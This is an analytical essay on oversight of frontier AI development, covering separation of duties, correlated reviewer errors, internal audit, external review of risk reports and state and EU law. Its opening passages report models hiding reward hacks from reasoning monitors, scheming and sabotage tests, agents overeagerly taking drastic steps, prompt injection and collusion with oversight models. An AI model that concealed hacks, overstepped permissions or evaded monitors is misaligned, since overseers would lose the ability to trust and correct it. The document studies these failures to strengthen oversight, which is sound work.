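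Both results are reassuring if the models behave the same way outside a test. Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes two methods. One uses an automated auditor in simulated environments, and the other plants opportunities for sabotage in code from real internal alignment research. The planted opportunities should be harder for a model to recognise as a test.

The wording of a scenario can affect the result. A reader commenting on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* notes that sabotage became less common when the investigating agent removed phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the scenarios. The reader also notes that models that suspected a test sometimes behaved better and sometimes worse. A count of sabotage attempts may therefore be too high or too low, and it is hard to tell which.

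Google's experience also shows how training can make a monitor less useful. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The experiment was a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

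Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, so the model didn't become more honest. If those signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46 (126 × 0.364). Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen the model talk about hacking less and might have concluded that it had improved. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

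### When is one model independent of another?

A reviewer adds little protection if whatever misleads the agent also misleads the reviewer. Two models can be independent of each other in four respects:

- Training: different developers, data or training methods shaped them.
- Information: the reviewer doesn't rely on what the agent tells it or on the text that misled the agent.
- Instructions: the reviewer's task is to find problems, not to finish the agent's work.
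- Access: the agent can't change the reviewer, its rules or its verdict.

Current systems have some of these but not others:

| | Auto-review | Auto mode | Opus 4.6 repairing its own tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Both models come from OpenAI | Both models come from Anthropic | The same model |
| Information | The reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools, but not its hidden reasoning | The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools | The model worked with the test code and the results |
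| Instructions | A separate policy for approving requests | Separate rules for blocking actions | To fix the tools and analyse the results |
| Access | The agent can't approve its own requests | The agent can't approve its own requests | The model worked on the tools that measured it |

Shared training can give two models the same blind spots. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions in a test. In real use, half of the agent's dangerous actions might come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares. If the reviewer missed 60% of those and still missed 10% of the rest, its overall miss rate would be 35%.

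Anthropic's own results suggest that a classifier reviewing an agent's actions can make the same mistake as the agent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but, like an overeager agent, treated a vague request as permission for a drastic step. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. This doesn't prove that shared training was the cause, since a human reviewer might misread the request too.

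Guarding against prompt injection mainly requires a reviewer whose information is independent of the agent's. Anthropic's classifier never reads the web page that hijacked the agent, so instructions on that page can't reach it directly. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. Without this material, the classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it wants to delete or made it up. However, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions when it was given more of the record. OpenAI shows its reviewer tool output, which supplies context but may also contain the attacker's text.

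Scheming is the hardest case, because a flaw in training that gave the agent a hidden goal could have given the reviewer the same goal. An older reviewer may have been trained before the flaw appeared, but it is usually less capable, and Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks. A rival company's model would be more independent, though companies train on much of the same public text, and few companies would want to send a competitor their unreleased code.

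Independent access is easier to arrange. Anthropic could have used Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, for the repairs. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of practical software engineering, Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. Opus 4.6 was better at some other tasks, including command-line work, so using the older model might have slowed the team down. The two models also share much of their training, so they could have missed the same problems, but Opus 4.6 would no longer have been repairing the tools used to test it.

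## Separating those who build, test, approve and monitor

Having a different model repair a model's tests follows an old bookkeeping rule that the employee who orders goods shouldn't also confirm their arrival and pay for them. The rule is an example of separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person or system can complete it alone. AI companies already use separation of duties to protect their models' weights, but they apply it less consistently when they judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

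### From two keys to four jobs

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing secure computers. Under one of them, "separation of privilege", a lock that needs two keys is better than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can keep the keys. Once the keys are held separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. The paper's examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

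In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that military systems mostly protected secrets, while businesses cared more about fraud and error in their records. They were interested in processes whose steps could be divided among several people. When a company buys a machine part, for example, different employees might authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. A buyer who invents an order then can't easily profit from it, because a colleague would have to record the arrival of a part that never came.

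Clark and Wilson also applied the rule to software. Whoever creates or certifies a program that changes the company's records may not run it on the real records. For the invented model Heron, the rule would bar the engineer who writes the scoring program from producing the official score.

The US standards agency NIST lists separation of duties as control AC-5 in its security catalogue. The control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating and to set access permissions to match.

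NIST mostly lets organisations choose which duties to separate, but its guidance, quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, specifies that people who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. The case of Anthropic's contractors shows why, because a single setting turned off both the biology filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Such an arrangement can hide a failure even if nobody is dishonest. NIST also warns that violations can span several systems. For example, an engineer might be a developer in the code repository and an administrator in the logging system, and neither system alone would reveal the conflict.

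### Two rules that are easy to confuse with it

Least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, gives each person and program only the access their job requires. This limits the damage from an accident but doesn't determine how jobs are divided. At a start-up where one engineer trains Heron, tests it and approves its release, that engineer needs access for all three tasks, so the company can follow least privilege perfectly without separating them.

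Two-person approval requires two people to agree to a single act, such as copying Heron's weights. NIST lists it separately from separation of duties, under the name "dual authorization". Two managers from the launch team could satisfy it, even if both had helped build the model and wanted it released. Separation of duties would rule them out because they had helped build it.

Least privilege can even weaken review. When Anthropic narrowed the guaranteed readership of its fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, it explained that some information might be both material to the risk assessment and sensitive enough to need tighter restrictions. That is reasonable, but it means fewer colleagues can check whether the most sensitive evidence supports the conclusion. Two hundred readers are still plenty if enough of them work outside the teams that wrote the report, but the policy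 doesn't require this.

### A rule for conflicting roles

Many organisations give permissions to roles, such as "evaluator", and then assign those roles to people. To separate duties, an organisation lists conflicting roles and picks a number n, at least 2. Nobody may hold n or more of the listed roles.

In symbols, if R is the set of conflicting roles, then for every person u:

|roles(u) ∩ R| ≤ n − 1

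Suppose R contains four roles. With n = 2, each person can hold only one of them, so the company needs at least four people. With n = 3, each person can hold two, so two people could cover all four. In general, m roles require at least m ÷ (n − 1) people, rounded up.

The choice of n doesn't distinguish bad combinations of roles from harmless ones. With n = 3, the same person could build Heron and grant its waivers, which is much worse than, say, testing it and looking after the monitor. A company can add a stricter rule, with n = 2, for the worst pairs.

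Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, distinguish such rules about roles from the policy they are meant to enforce, which is that a sensitive task needs at least a certain number of people to cooperate. A company can follow the rules and still violate the policy. For example, it might forbid anyone to be both evaluator and approver, then create a "launch manager" role with the permissions of both. Nobody would hold two conflicting roles, but one person could test Heron and approve it. An auditor should therefore check what each person can do rather than rely on job titles.

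The ban can be permanent or apply only within a single task. Under a permanent ban, an evaluator can never approve waivers for any model. Under a single-task ban, the same person could evaluate Heron and approve waivers for a different model. Similarly, an accounting department may let a clerk prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, but not issue the cheque for a voucher they prepared.

A ban within a task needs fewer people, which matters when few people understand the work. It also requires a reliable record of who did what on each model. The main weakness of such a ban is that two people who regularly review each other's models can start trading favours, perhaps without discussing it. The company also has to define what counts as a task. If it treats each update to Heron as a new task, a developer of the original could approve a waiver for the update a week later.

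For an AI company, the permanent ban makes the most sense for the people who grant waivers or administer monitors, since these jobs don't require having recently trained a model. Developers and evaluators could swap roles from one model to the next, as long as updates to a model count as part of the same model.

### The roles at an AI company

The table applies these rules to a company like Heron's.

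| Role | What the holder does | What the holder may not also do for the same model | What an AI agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Trains the model, writes its code, requests waivers | Score its official tests, grant its waivers or change its monitor | Write code that somebody else reviews |
| Evaluator | Chooses, runs and scores the tests | Build the model or grant its waivers | Run tests and draft the analysis, but not repair the tools that measure it |
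| Waiver approver | Grants, refuses and ends waivers | Build or test the model, or be responsible for its launch date | Check that a request is complete, but not grant it |
| Monitor administrator | Configures the monitor and keeps its logs | Build the model, grant its waivers or set the permissions of the agents under watch | Search the logs without being able to edit them |

AI agents make it harder to count who holds each role. If each running copy of a model counted as a separate holder, a company could comply by filling all four roles with four copies of Heron. It makes more sense to count all copies of a model as one holder. An agent's roles should also count towards the person who directs it. Otherwise, a developer who isn't allowed to score Heron's tests could start an agent to score them.

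Applied strictly, this rule would exclude Claude from a great deal of work. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, which makes it a developer of nearly everything there, so no Claude model could help evaluate the next one. Anthropic is unlikely to accept that, and would lose a useful tool if it did. A more practical rule would let an agent do work for a role without holding that role. Claude could draft the analysis of a test, but a person would sign it after checking a sample of the answers with tools that Claude didn't write or repair.

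The table leaves out the power to assign the roles. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the problem by asking whether a man named O'Hara could ever read a file called X. To find out, one has to check whether he has access now, whether he can change the list of people with access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. Likewise, a developer who can't grant waivers but can appoint the person who does can get the same result with one more step.

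### When two approvers make the same mistake

Adding a second approver helps less than it seems to if both tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose an approver passes 20% of bad waivers, meaning those a careful and impartial person would refuse. The company adds a second approver with the same error rate and requires both to agree. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of bad waivers get through (0.2 × 0.2).

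The correlation, written ρ, measures how much their mistakes coincide. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the approvers always make the same ones. If each approver has an error rate of p, the definition of correlation is:

ρ = (P(both pass) − p²) ÷ p(1 − p)

Here p² is how often both would pass a bad waiver by chance, and p(1 − p) is the variance of each approver's mistakes. Rearranging gives:

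P(both pass) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%.

| Approvers | Bad waivers that pass, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| One | 20 |
| Two, independent | 4 |
| Two, with correlation 0.5 | 12 |
| Two, with correlation 1 | 20 |

The second approver catches 16 of the first one's 20 mistakes if they are independent, but only 8 if the correlation is 0.5.

A shared deadline can produce this correlation without any collusion. For example, one bad waiver in three might arrive just before a launch. Suppose both approvers catch every bad waiver at other times, but just before a launch each independently passes 60% of them. Each approver then passes 20% of bad waivers overall (⅓ × 60%), and both pass 12% (⅓ × 36%), as with a correlation of 0.5. Someone who watched the approvers work on any single waiver would see two people deciding independently, because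 the correlation comes from the launch schedule they share.

A shared employer has a similar effect. Two colleagues have often read the same internal documents and absorbed the same view of which risks are serious. The same executive may decide their promotions. If both hold shares in the company, they also have the same financial interest in the answer.

Shared evidence may be the most neglected source of shared error. If Heron's scoring program is wrong, two approvers who rely on the same score can both be misled, however honest and independent they are. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to minimise the mechanisms that all users depend on, and a single scoring program is such a mechanism. An approver who sees the raw answers is much more likely to notice a fault that doesn't show in the score.

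A second approver can also make the first one less careful. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra guards at nuclear sites can reduce security, partly because each guard may leave the work to the others. If having a colleague raised each approver's error rate from 20% to 30%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would both approve 19.5% of bad waivers (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21), almost the same as the 20% that one approver working alone would let through.

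The 20% and the 0.5 are invented, but a company could measure its own figures. It could occasionally submit a fake waiver request that deserves refusal, have both approvers write down their decisions before they talk, and count how often both wrongly approve it. The company should cancel any approved fakes before they take effect.

### Where companies already divide the work

The companies' security plans divide power quite carefully. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for stronger safeguards that it called non-binding. It intended to require multi-party authorisation and code review so that nobody kept permanent high-level access to model weights. The security team would review infrastructure changes, so the people making a change would not be the ones checking it.

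OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions separation of duties by name. For models at the High level, it requires that access to systems and data follow this principle and least privilege, and that more than one person approve infrastructure changes. The framework lists an "uneditable database" of agents' actions as an example of a safeguard, not a requirement. OpenAI pairs the database with programs that later search it for harm, and suggests deadlines for those searches.

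Saltzer and Schroeder compare a reliable record of break-ins to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can still get into, but not without leaving visible damage. They add that break-ins to computers seldom leave such damage, and that a clever attacker can erase the stored traces. An uneditable log addresses the second problem. But a record of a deleted database doesn't restore the data, so somebody independent of the agent and its user still has to look at the log.

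Anthropic's most ambitious proposal is for companies whose models have crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic recommends that they adopt controls to stop even malicious insiders with the highest level of access from using models to cause a catastrophe. These controls should restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", as well as the most privileged technical staff. They would have to cover unauthorised changes to the models and internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public products.

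This, too, is only an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic itself plans to achieve "eyes on everything" by keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. That would be a large improvement on a cluster where nobody was monitoring the agents. But Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who will administer the logs, or whether the chief executive could have them switched off. If an administrator can be dismissed for refusing to switch them off, the system restricts the chief executive less than it appears to.

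The proposed controls also concern misuse of the models, not the approval of releases. A chief executive who couldn't secretly use Heron to design a weapon could still approve its release with inadequate safeguards.

OpenAI's leadership holds several of the conflicting roles. It decides on releases, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, and decides on changes to the framework after hearing the group's recommendation. The group consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which gives it a range of expertise. But the framework has no rule that members must step aside when the group reviews their own team's work, though such a rule would take very little effort to add.

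### How Anthropic's "separate internal reviewers" disappeared

Anthropic added internal criticism of its risk assessments to the Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. When it introduced Risk Reports in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026, it promised that "separate internal reviewers" would provide comprehensive feedback on each one. In version 3.1, effective April 2, Anthropic promised only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", and added that it might use the feedback to improve the report. Version 3.4 keeps this wording.

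The change is small, but it removes a requirement. The original wording required someone separate to review the report, while the current wording lets Anthropic ask the drafters' own teammates. Perhaps Anthropic still uses separate reviewers.

Anthropic hasn't explained why it dropped the word "separate". The changelog lists "how we use internal feedback on Risk Reports" among three changes it describes as mostly clarifications. The announcement on Anthropic's policy page that day described two other changes, a clearer threshold for automated research and the company's freedom to pause. It mentioned "smaller edits for style and clarity" but not the reviewers.

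The added sentence suggests a possible reason. Once reviewers' comments help shape a report, the reviewers are partly its authors, and calling them separate becomes awkward. Anthropic may also have wanted comments from many employees instead of a few designated reviewers. Both aims would be reasonable and compatible with keeping separate reviewers. The company could invite comments from everyone while the report is still a draft, then have two or three people who took no part in it criticise the final version.

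### Internal audit and three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". Jonas Schuett, in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), proposed that AI companies do the same:

1. Research and product teams manage the risks that their own work creates.
2. Risk and compliance staff advise those teams, set standards and challenge their judgments.
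3. Internal auditors check whether the whole arrangement works, and report to the board.

The arrangement resembles the table of roles but adds an internal auditor, who examines how the others do their jobs. Developers and evaluators assess whether Heron is dangerous, while the auditor checks whether the evaluators ran the tests they reported, whether each waiver had an end date, and whether the monitor was on.

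In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argued that auditors should be independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. The auditors could find safety practices that don't work and give directors a more accurate picture of the risk. This would partly solve the problem of directors hearing only management's account of a release.

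An auditor might have caught the contractors' missing filters by sending a harmless test message through every platform once a month and checking that the filter flagged it. That would probably have exposed the fault within weeks instead of eleven months, but only if the auditor knew that the contractors' platforms existed and belonged on the list, which the February Risk Report apparently overlooked.

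Neither company's safety framework goes this far. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but doesn't require the reviewers to be independent of management. OpenAI asks the Safety Advisory Group to oversee adherence to the framework, but the group also advises on each release. An auditor who had advised on Heron's release would find it awkward to conclude that the advice broke the rules.

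Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. Some evidence from banks supports these worries. In *The "Four Lines of Defence Model" for Financial Institutions* (2015), Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto found recurring weaknesses in how banks had used the three lines. Risk-takers had bad incentives, risk staff lacked independence and skills, and internal auditors assessed risks inadequately. Arndorfer and Minto recommended closer cooperation with external auditors and bank supervisors.

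Internal audit at AI companies is therefore easier to justify for procedures than for scientific judgments. An auditor doesn't need to be an expert in biology to establish that a filter was off or that nobody approved a waiver. It is much harder for an auditor to judge whether Heron's 65% reflects a serious danger, and an audit report that seemed to settle the matter could do harm by reassuring the board.

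### Cost, delay and scarce expertise

Dividing the work means paying more people and waiting for them. Requiring two approvals also blocks more good waivers, because either approver can refuse. If each wrongly refuses 10% of good waivers, two independent approvers will together refuse 19%. If their wrongful refusals have a correlation of 0.5, they will refuse 14.5%. Independence therefore improves protection against bad waivers but also increases needless refusals.

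This is a good argument for reserving the full procedure for decisions that could do serious harm. Fixing a typo in a test's instructions doesn't need four people. For a frontier release, a few extra salaries are trivial next to the cost of training the model, so money is a weak objection. Delay is a stronger objection, but much of the work can happen in parallel. The waiver approver can read Heron's safeguards while the evaluators are still running its tests.

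Independent approvers with enough expertise are hard to find. The people who best understand a new model are usually those who built it, and an approver from another department may not know which questions to ask. When the roles are separated, developers can still explain the model, help draw out its abilities and object to a faulty test, as long as somebody else makes the decision.

An independent approver can also be worth having even if they know less. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, once the first insider has passed a bad waiver, the second passes it 60% of the time (0.12 ÷ 0.20), so 12% of bad waivers get past both. An independent outsider would do better as the second approver even if they wrongly passed half of all bad waivers, two and a half times the insider's error rate, because only 10% would get past both (0.2 × 0.5). The outsider might also refuse more good waivers,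 so the company would still want to train them.

### Collusion and a common superior

Separation of duties makes wrongdoing harder by requiring people to collude, so it fails if they do. Clark and Wilson accepted this limit but thought the method had worked very well against fraud in practice. They suggested choosing at random who performs each step, so that conspirators can't count on being assigned to the same case.

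Choosing reviewers at random helps much less with AI systems. If every reviewer is a copy of the same model, it makes no difference which copy gets the case. OpenAI's framework lists "colluding with oversight models" among the ways a model might undermine its safeguards, and OpenAI plans further research on that ability.

Fraud is also an imperfect comparison for human approvers. An embezzler has to find an accomplice and risks exposure by asking. A manager who believes Heron is safe can persuade colleagues openly, and they may agree for bad reasons without anyone conspiring. At AI companies, correlated mistakes are probably a more common danger than collusion, though a rare act of collusion could do great damage.

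The hardest objection to answer is that all four roles may report to the same person. A company can appoint a different developer, evaluator, waiver approver and monitor administrator and comply with every rule in the table, while the chief executive still decides the pay and prospects of all four. Knowing which answer the chief executive would welcome may be enough to influence them, even without an improper order.

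Internal audit partly meets this objection because auditors report to the board. But auditors mostly examine decisions afterwards, while a waiver approver has to say no beforehand. To protect the approver in the same way, a committee of directors who don't work for the company could appoint that person for a fixed term, set their pay without reference to launches, and be the only body able to dismiss them. At OpenAI, the Board's Safety and Security Committee could choose the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, whom leadership now appoints. The chief executive could still argue for a waiver, but would have to persuade the approver.

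## Outside reviewers, laws and staff reports

Directors can protect an approver from the chief executive, but the approver still works for the company. Outside reviewers and regulators are not its employees, and a staff member who reports a breach can tell them where to look. How well an outside check works depends on who can start it, who chooses and pays the people doing it, what they see, and whether they can stop anything.

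### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic to obtain an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research.

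The condition about redactions is reasonable, since outsiders can check a fully published report for themselves. It also doesn't depend on the executives alone, because the chief executive, the RSO, the Board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each find that a report is significantly redacted. But only Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable.

It is already unclear how this works in practice. Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met it, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, but the policy defines "highly capable" model by model, so Anthropic could argue that it has met the threshold without yet having a model that triggers the review.

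That would be a strained reading, because the policy's list of plans for the threshold includes review by at least one "disinterested" outside party and sets no condition about redactions. A footnote weakens this objection by describing the list as an overview that adds no separate commitments. The RSO would decide which reading applies, but Anthropic could avoid the dispute by having its next Risk Report reviewed whether or not the policy requires it.

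Anthropic disclosed the determination in a prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The October 26 version of the prospectus warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and the November 2 version added that this had already happened. A company selling shares can be liable for misleading investors, which may explain why Anthropic told them before it told readers of its safety policy.

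Since April 29, 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, or of sections of it, even if neither condition holds. Executives therefore can't prevent a review by deciding that a model falls short of the threshold. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the Board, and the trust must approve them. But the review may be private, so the public might never learn the findings. Mowshowitz reports that the trust had not requested a review of the August report, and recommends that it do so next time. METR reviewed two sections anyway, under agreements with Anthropic.

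### Who can be a reviewer

Anthropic's ban on financial interests and close personal ties covers reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation's reporting chain. Reviewers must also have experience with dangerous-capability tests and have incentives to be candid. The policy's example of whom to avoid is teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A consultancy that earned 90% of its revenue from AI developers would not fit that description, but it might still lack the required incentives to be candid.

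The policy doesn't specify who pays, or whether a fee counts as a financial interest. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement. It can afford to work this way, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But METR still needs access to unreleased models and private data, and a developer that disliked its findings could withhold that access next time. A contract that guaranteed access for two years, whatever the findings, would protect a reviewer better than a rule about money alone.

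In October, Anthropic named two more evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Claude, under a partnership the two companies expanded in December 2025. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial interest in staying on good terms with it. That interest makes Accenture better suited to checking whether a control was switched on than to judging whether a model is too dangerous.

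### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic began with a pilot, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other unpublished material with METR, which agreed with the company that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

METR was more critical of the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report. In its review of the original text, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the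 conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including the results of its own evaluations.

This review was useful because it showed that the evidence didn't justify the conclusion, which a reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. But METR published the review on May 8, about three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so the review could improve the argument for the release but came too late to affect the decision.

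METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 before the model's release but relied heavily on Anthropic, its developer. METR had 10 business days of access and ran a few tests of its own, but its main evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. If one of the scores had been wrong, METR might well have repeated the mistake. Anthropic could also edit METR's draft summary, although METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these arrangements, so readers can at least allow for them.

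Anthropic has since offered much deeper access. On October 15, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", so that the evaluators could understand its systems nearly as well as its own staff do. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. In the spring, GovAI's reviewers had complained that outside review was too narrow and suggested that Anthropic could help build up organisations able to carry out such reviews, which the new arrangement partly does.

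The public sees much less than the evaluators do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions had occurred and list important evidence it couldn't discuss. Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models, which are probably close to the evidence behind the November 10 determination.

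Outsiders therefore can't check the reasoning themselves and have to trust METR's judgment. That is better than trusting Anthropic's, provided METR can publish conclusions that the company dislikes. The terms on this have improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the October 20 review of misalignment risks by Jurkovic and colleagues, who expected later agreements to have different terms. For the November 5 review of automated research, METR describes a right to redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on anything removed. Reviewers under the RSP must keep confidential information secret but are otherwise free to criticise the report or Anthropic's conduct.

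None of these reviews could delay a model. In a compulsory review, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of submitting it to the Board and the trust. By then, the chief executive and the RSO have normally approved it. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the Board and the trust consider the report, but doesn't yet require this.

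METR published its two reviews of the August report 67 and 83 days after the report came out. In the second, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, but it published this 113 days after that date, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in the meantime.

A company can give a review more force by choosing to wait for it. In a follow-up letter about the summer's agent incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether Anthropic would hold off on comparable training runs or deployments until METR finished an independent review. The office pointed out that OpenAI had held off on its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. If Anthropic committed in advance to wait for METR's findings before a release, METR would have something close to the power to block the release temporarily, without any change in the law.

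### The yearly review of procedure

Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review doesn't assess whether the resulting decisions were good. A reviewer might check whether the Board received its quarterly updates, or whether the trust approved the external reviewers. These are simple factual questions, so the review doesn't need an expert in biology or machine learning.

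Anthropic first promised this review in October 2024, so about two should be finished or under way by now. No result appears in the dated updates on Anthropic's policy page up to May 2026, and the RSP doesn't require the company to publish one. The page includes Anthropic's own account of its four shortfalls in 2024, but a self-review is a poor substitute for an outside one. Anthropic could publish a short list of the commitments checked, with a yes or no for each, without revealing much about its models.

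| Check at Anthropic | Who starts it | Who chooses the checker | What the checker sees | Can it stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory external review | Anthropic, when both conditions hold | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | The Risk Report, with redactions only for legal reasons | No |
| Review at the trust's request | The trust | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | The same report, or sections of it | No |
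| Employee-like access | Anthropic, voluntarily | Anthropic | Much of what employees see | Anthropic has announced no such power |
| Yearly procedural review | Anthropic | Anthropic | The policy doesn't specify | No |

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they approach subjects including risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity, and the danger that a model used internally might circumvent oversight.

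The California act leaves most of the content to the company. It requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require it to use any. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part. Reporting that none did would be embarrassing but lawful. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

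New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California ordinarily gives them 15 days. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, so the state should have officials whose regular job is to read the frameworks.

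The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. The Code of Practice for these models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is the easiest way for a company to show compliance with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still meet the act's requirements in some other way.

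Besides running their own tests, signatories to the code must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. The first is for a model at least as safe as another that has already been through the process. The second is for a company that searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call, but failed to appoint any. That company must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exception could matter a great deal.

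| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following its own framework | A large developer must comply with it | Much the same | Signatories must implement it, and the AI Act's own duties also apply |
| Changing the framework | Publish a material change and its justification within 30 days | Much the same | Record how and why it changed, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days |
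| Independent evaluation | Describe how the company uses third parties, and disclose their part in assessing new models | Much the same | Required, with two exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines differ more than the duties do. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, a 3% fine is €600 million. A $1 million fine would hardly affect the same company's launch date, although a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might.

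### Amending a framework to avoid a legal duty

Suppose Heron's makers have published their framework under California's law. If they release Heron with its score of 65% and without the extra safeguards, they break their framework and therefore the law. If they first raise the limit from 60% to 70%, they comply with the amended framework. They then have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so Heron could be public for weeks before they do.

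The law makes this riskier than it would be under a purely voluntary policy. The law bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. If the managers wrote that new science supported the 70% limit, and their emails showed that they had chosen it so that Heron would pass, the attorney general might have a case. Reporters and legislators can also examine the justification. But an honest explanation that the old limit was stricter than competitors' limits would probably be enough, because the law doesn't require a particular limit.

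In Europe, amending the framework would help the company much less, because its duty there doesn't depend entirely on its own rules. Heron's makers would still have to show that the systemic risk was acceptable and that they had done enough to reduce it. The AI Office could compare the old and new versions and ask why 65% had become safe. How well this works depends on whether the office has enough staff with the expertise to disagree.

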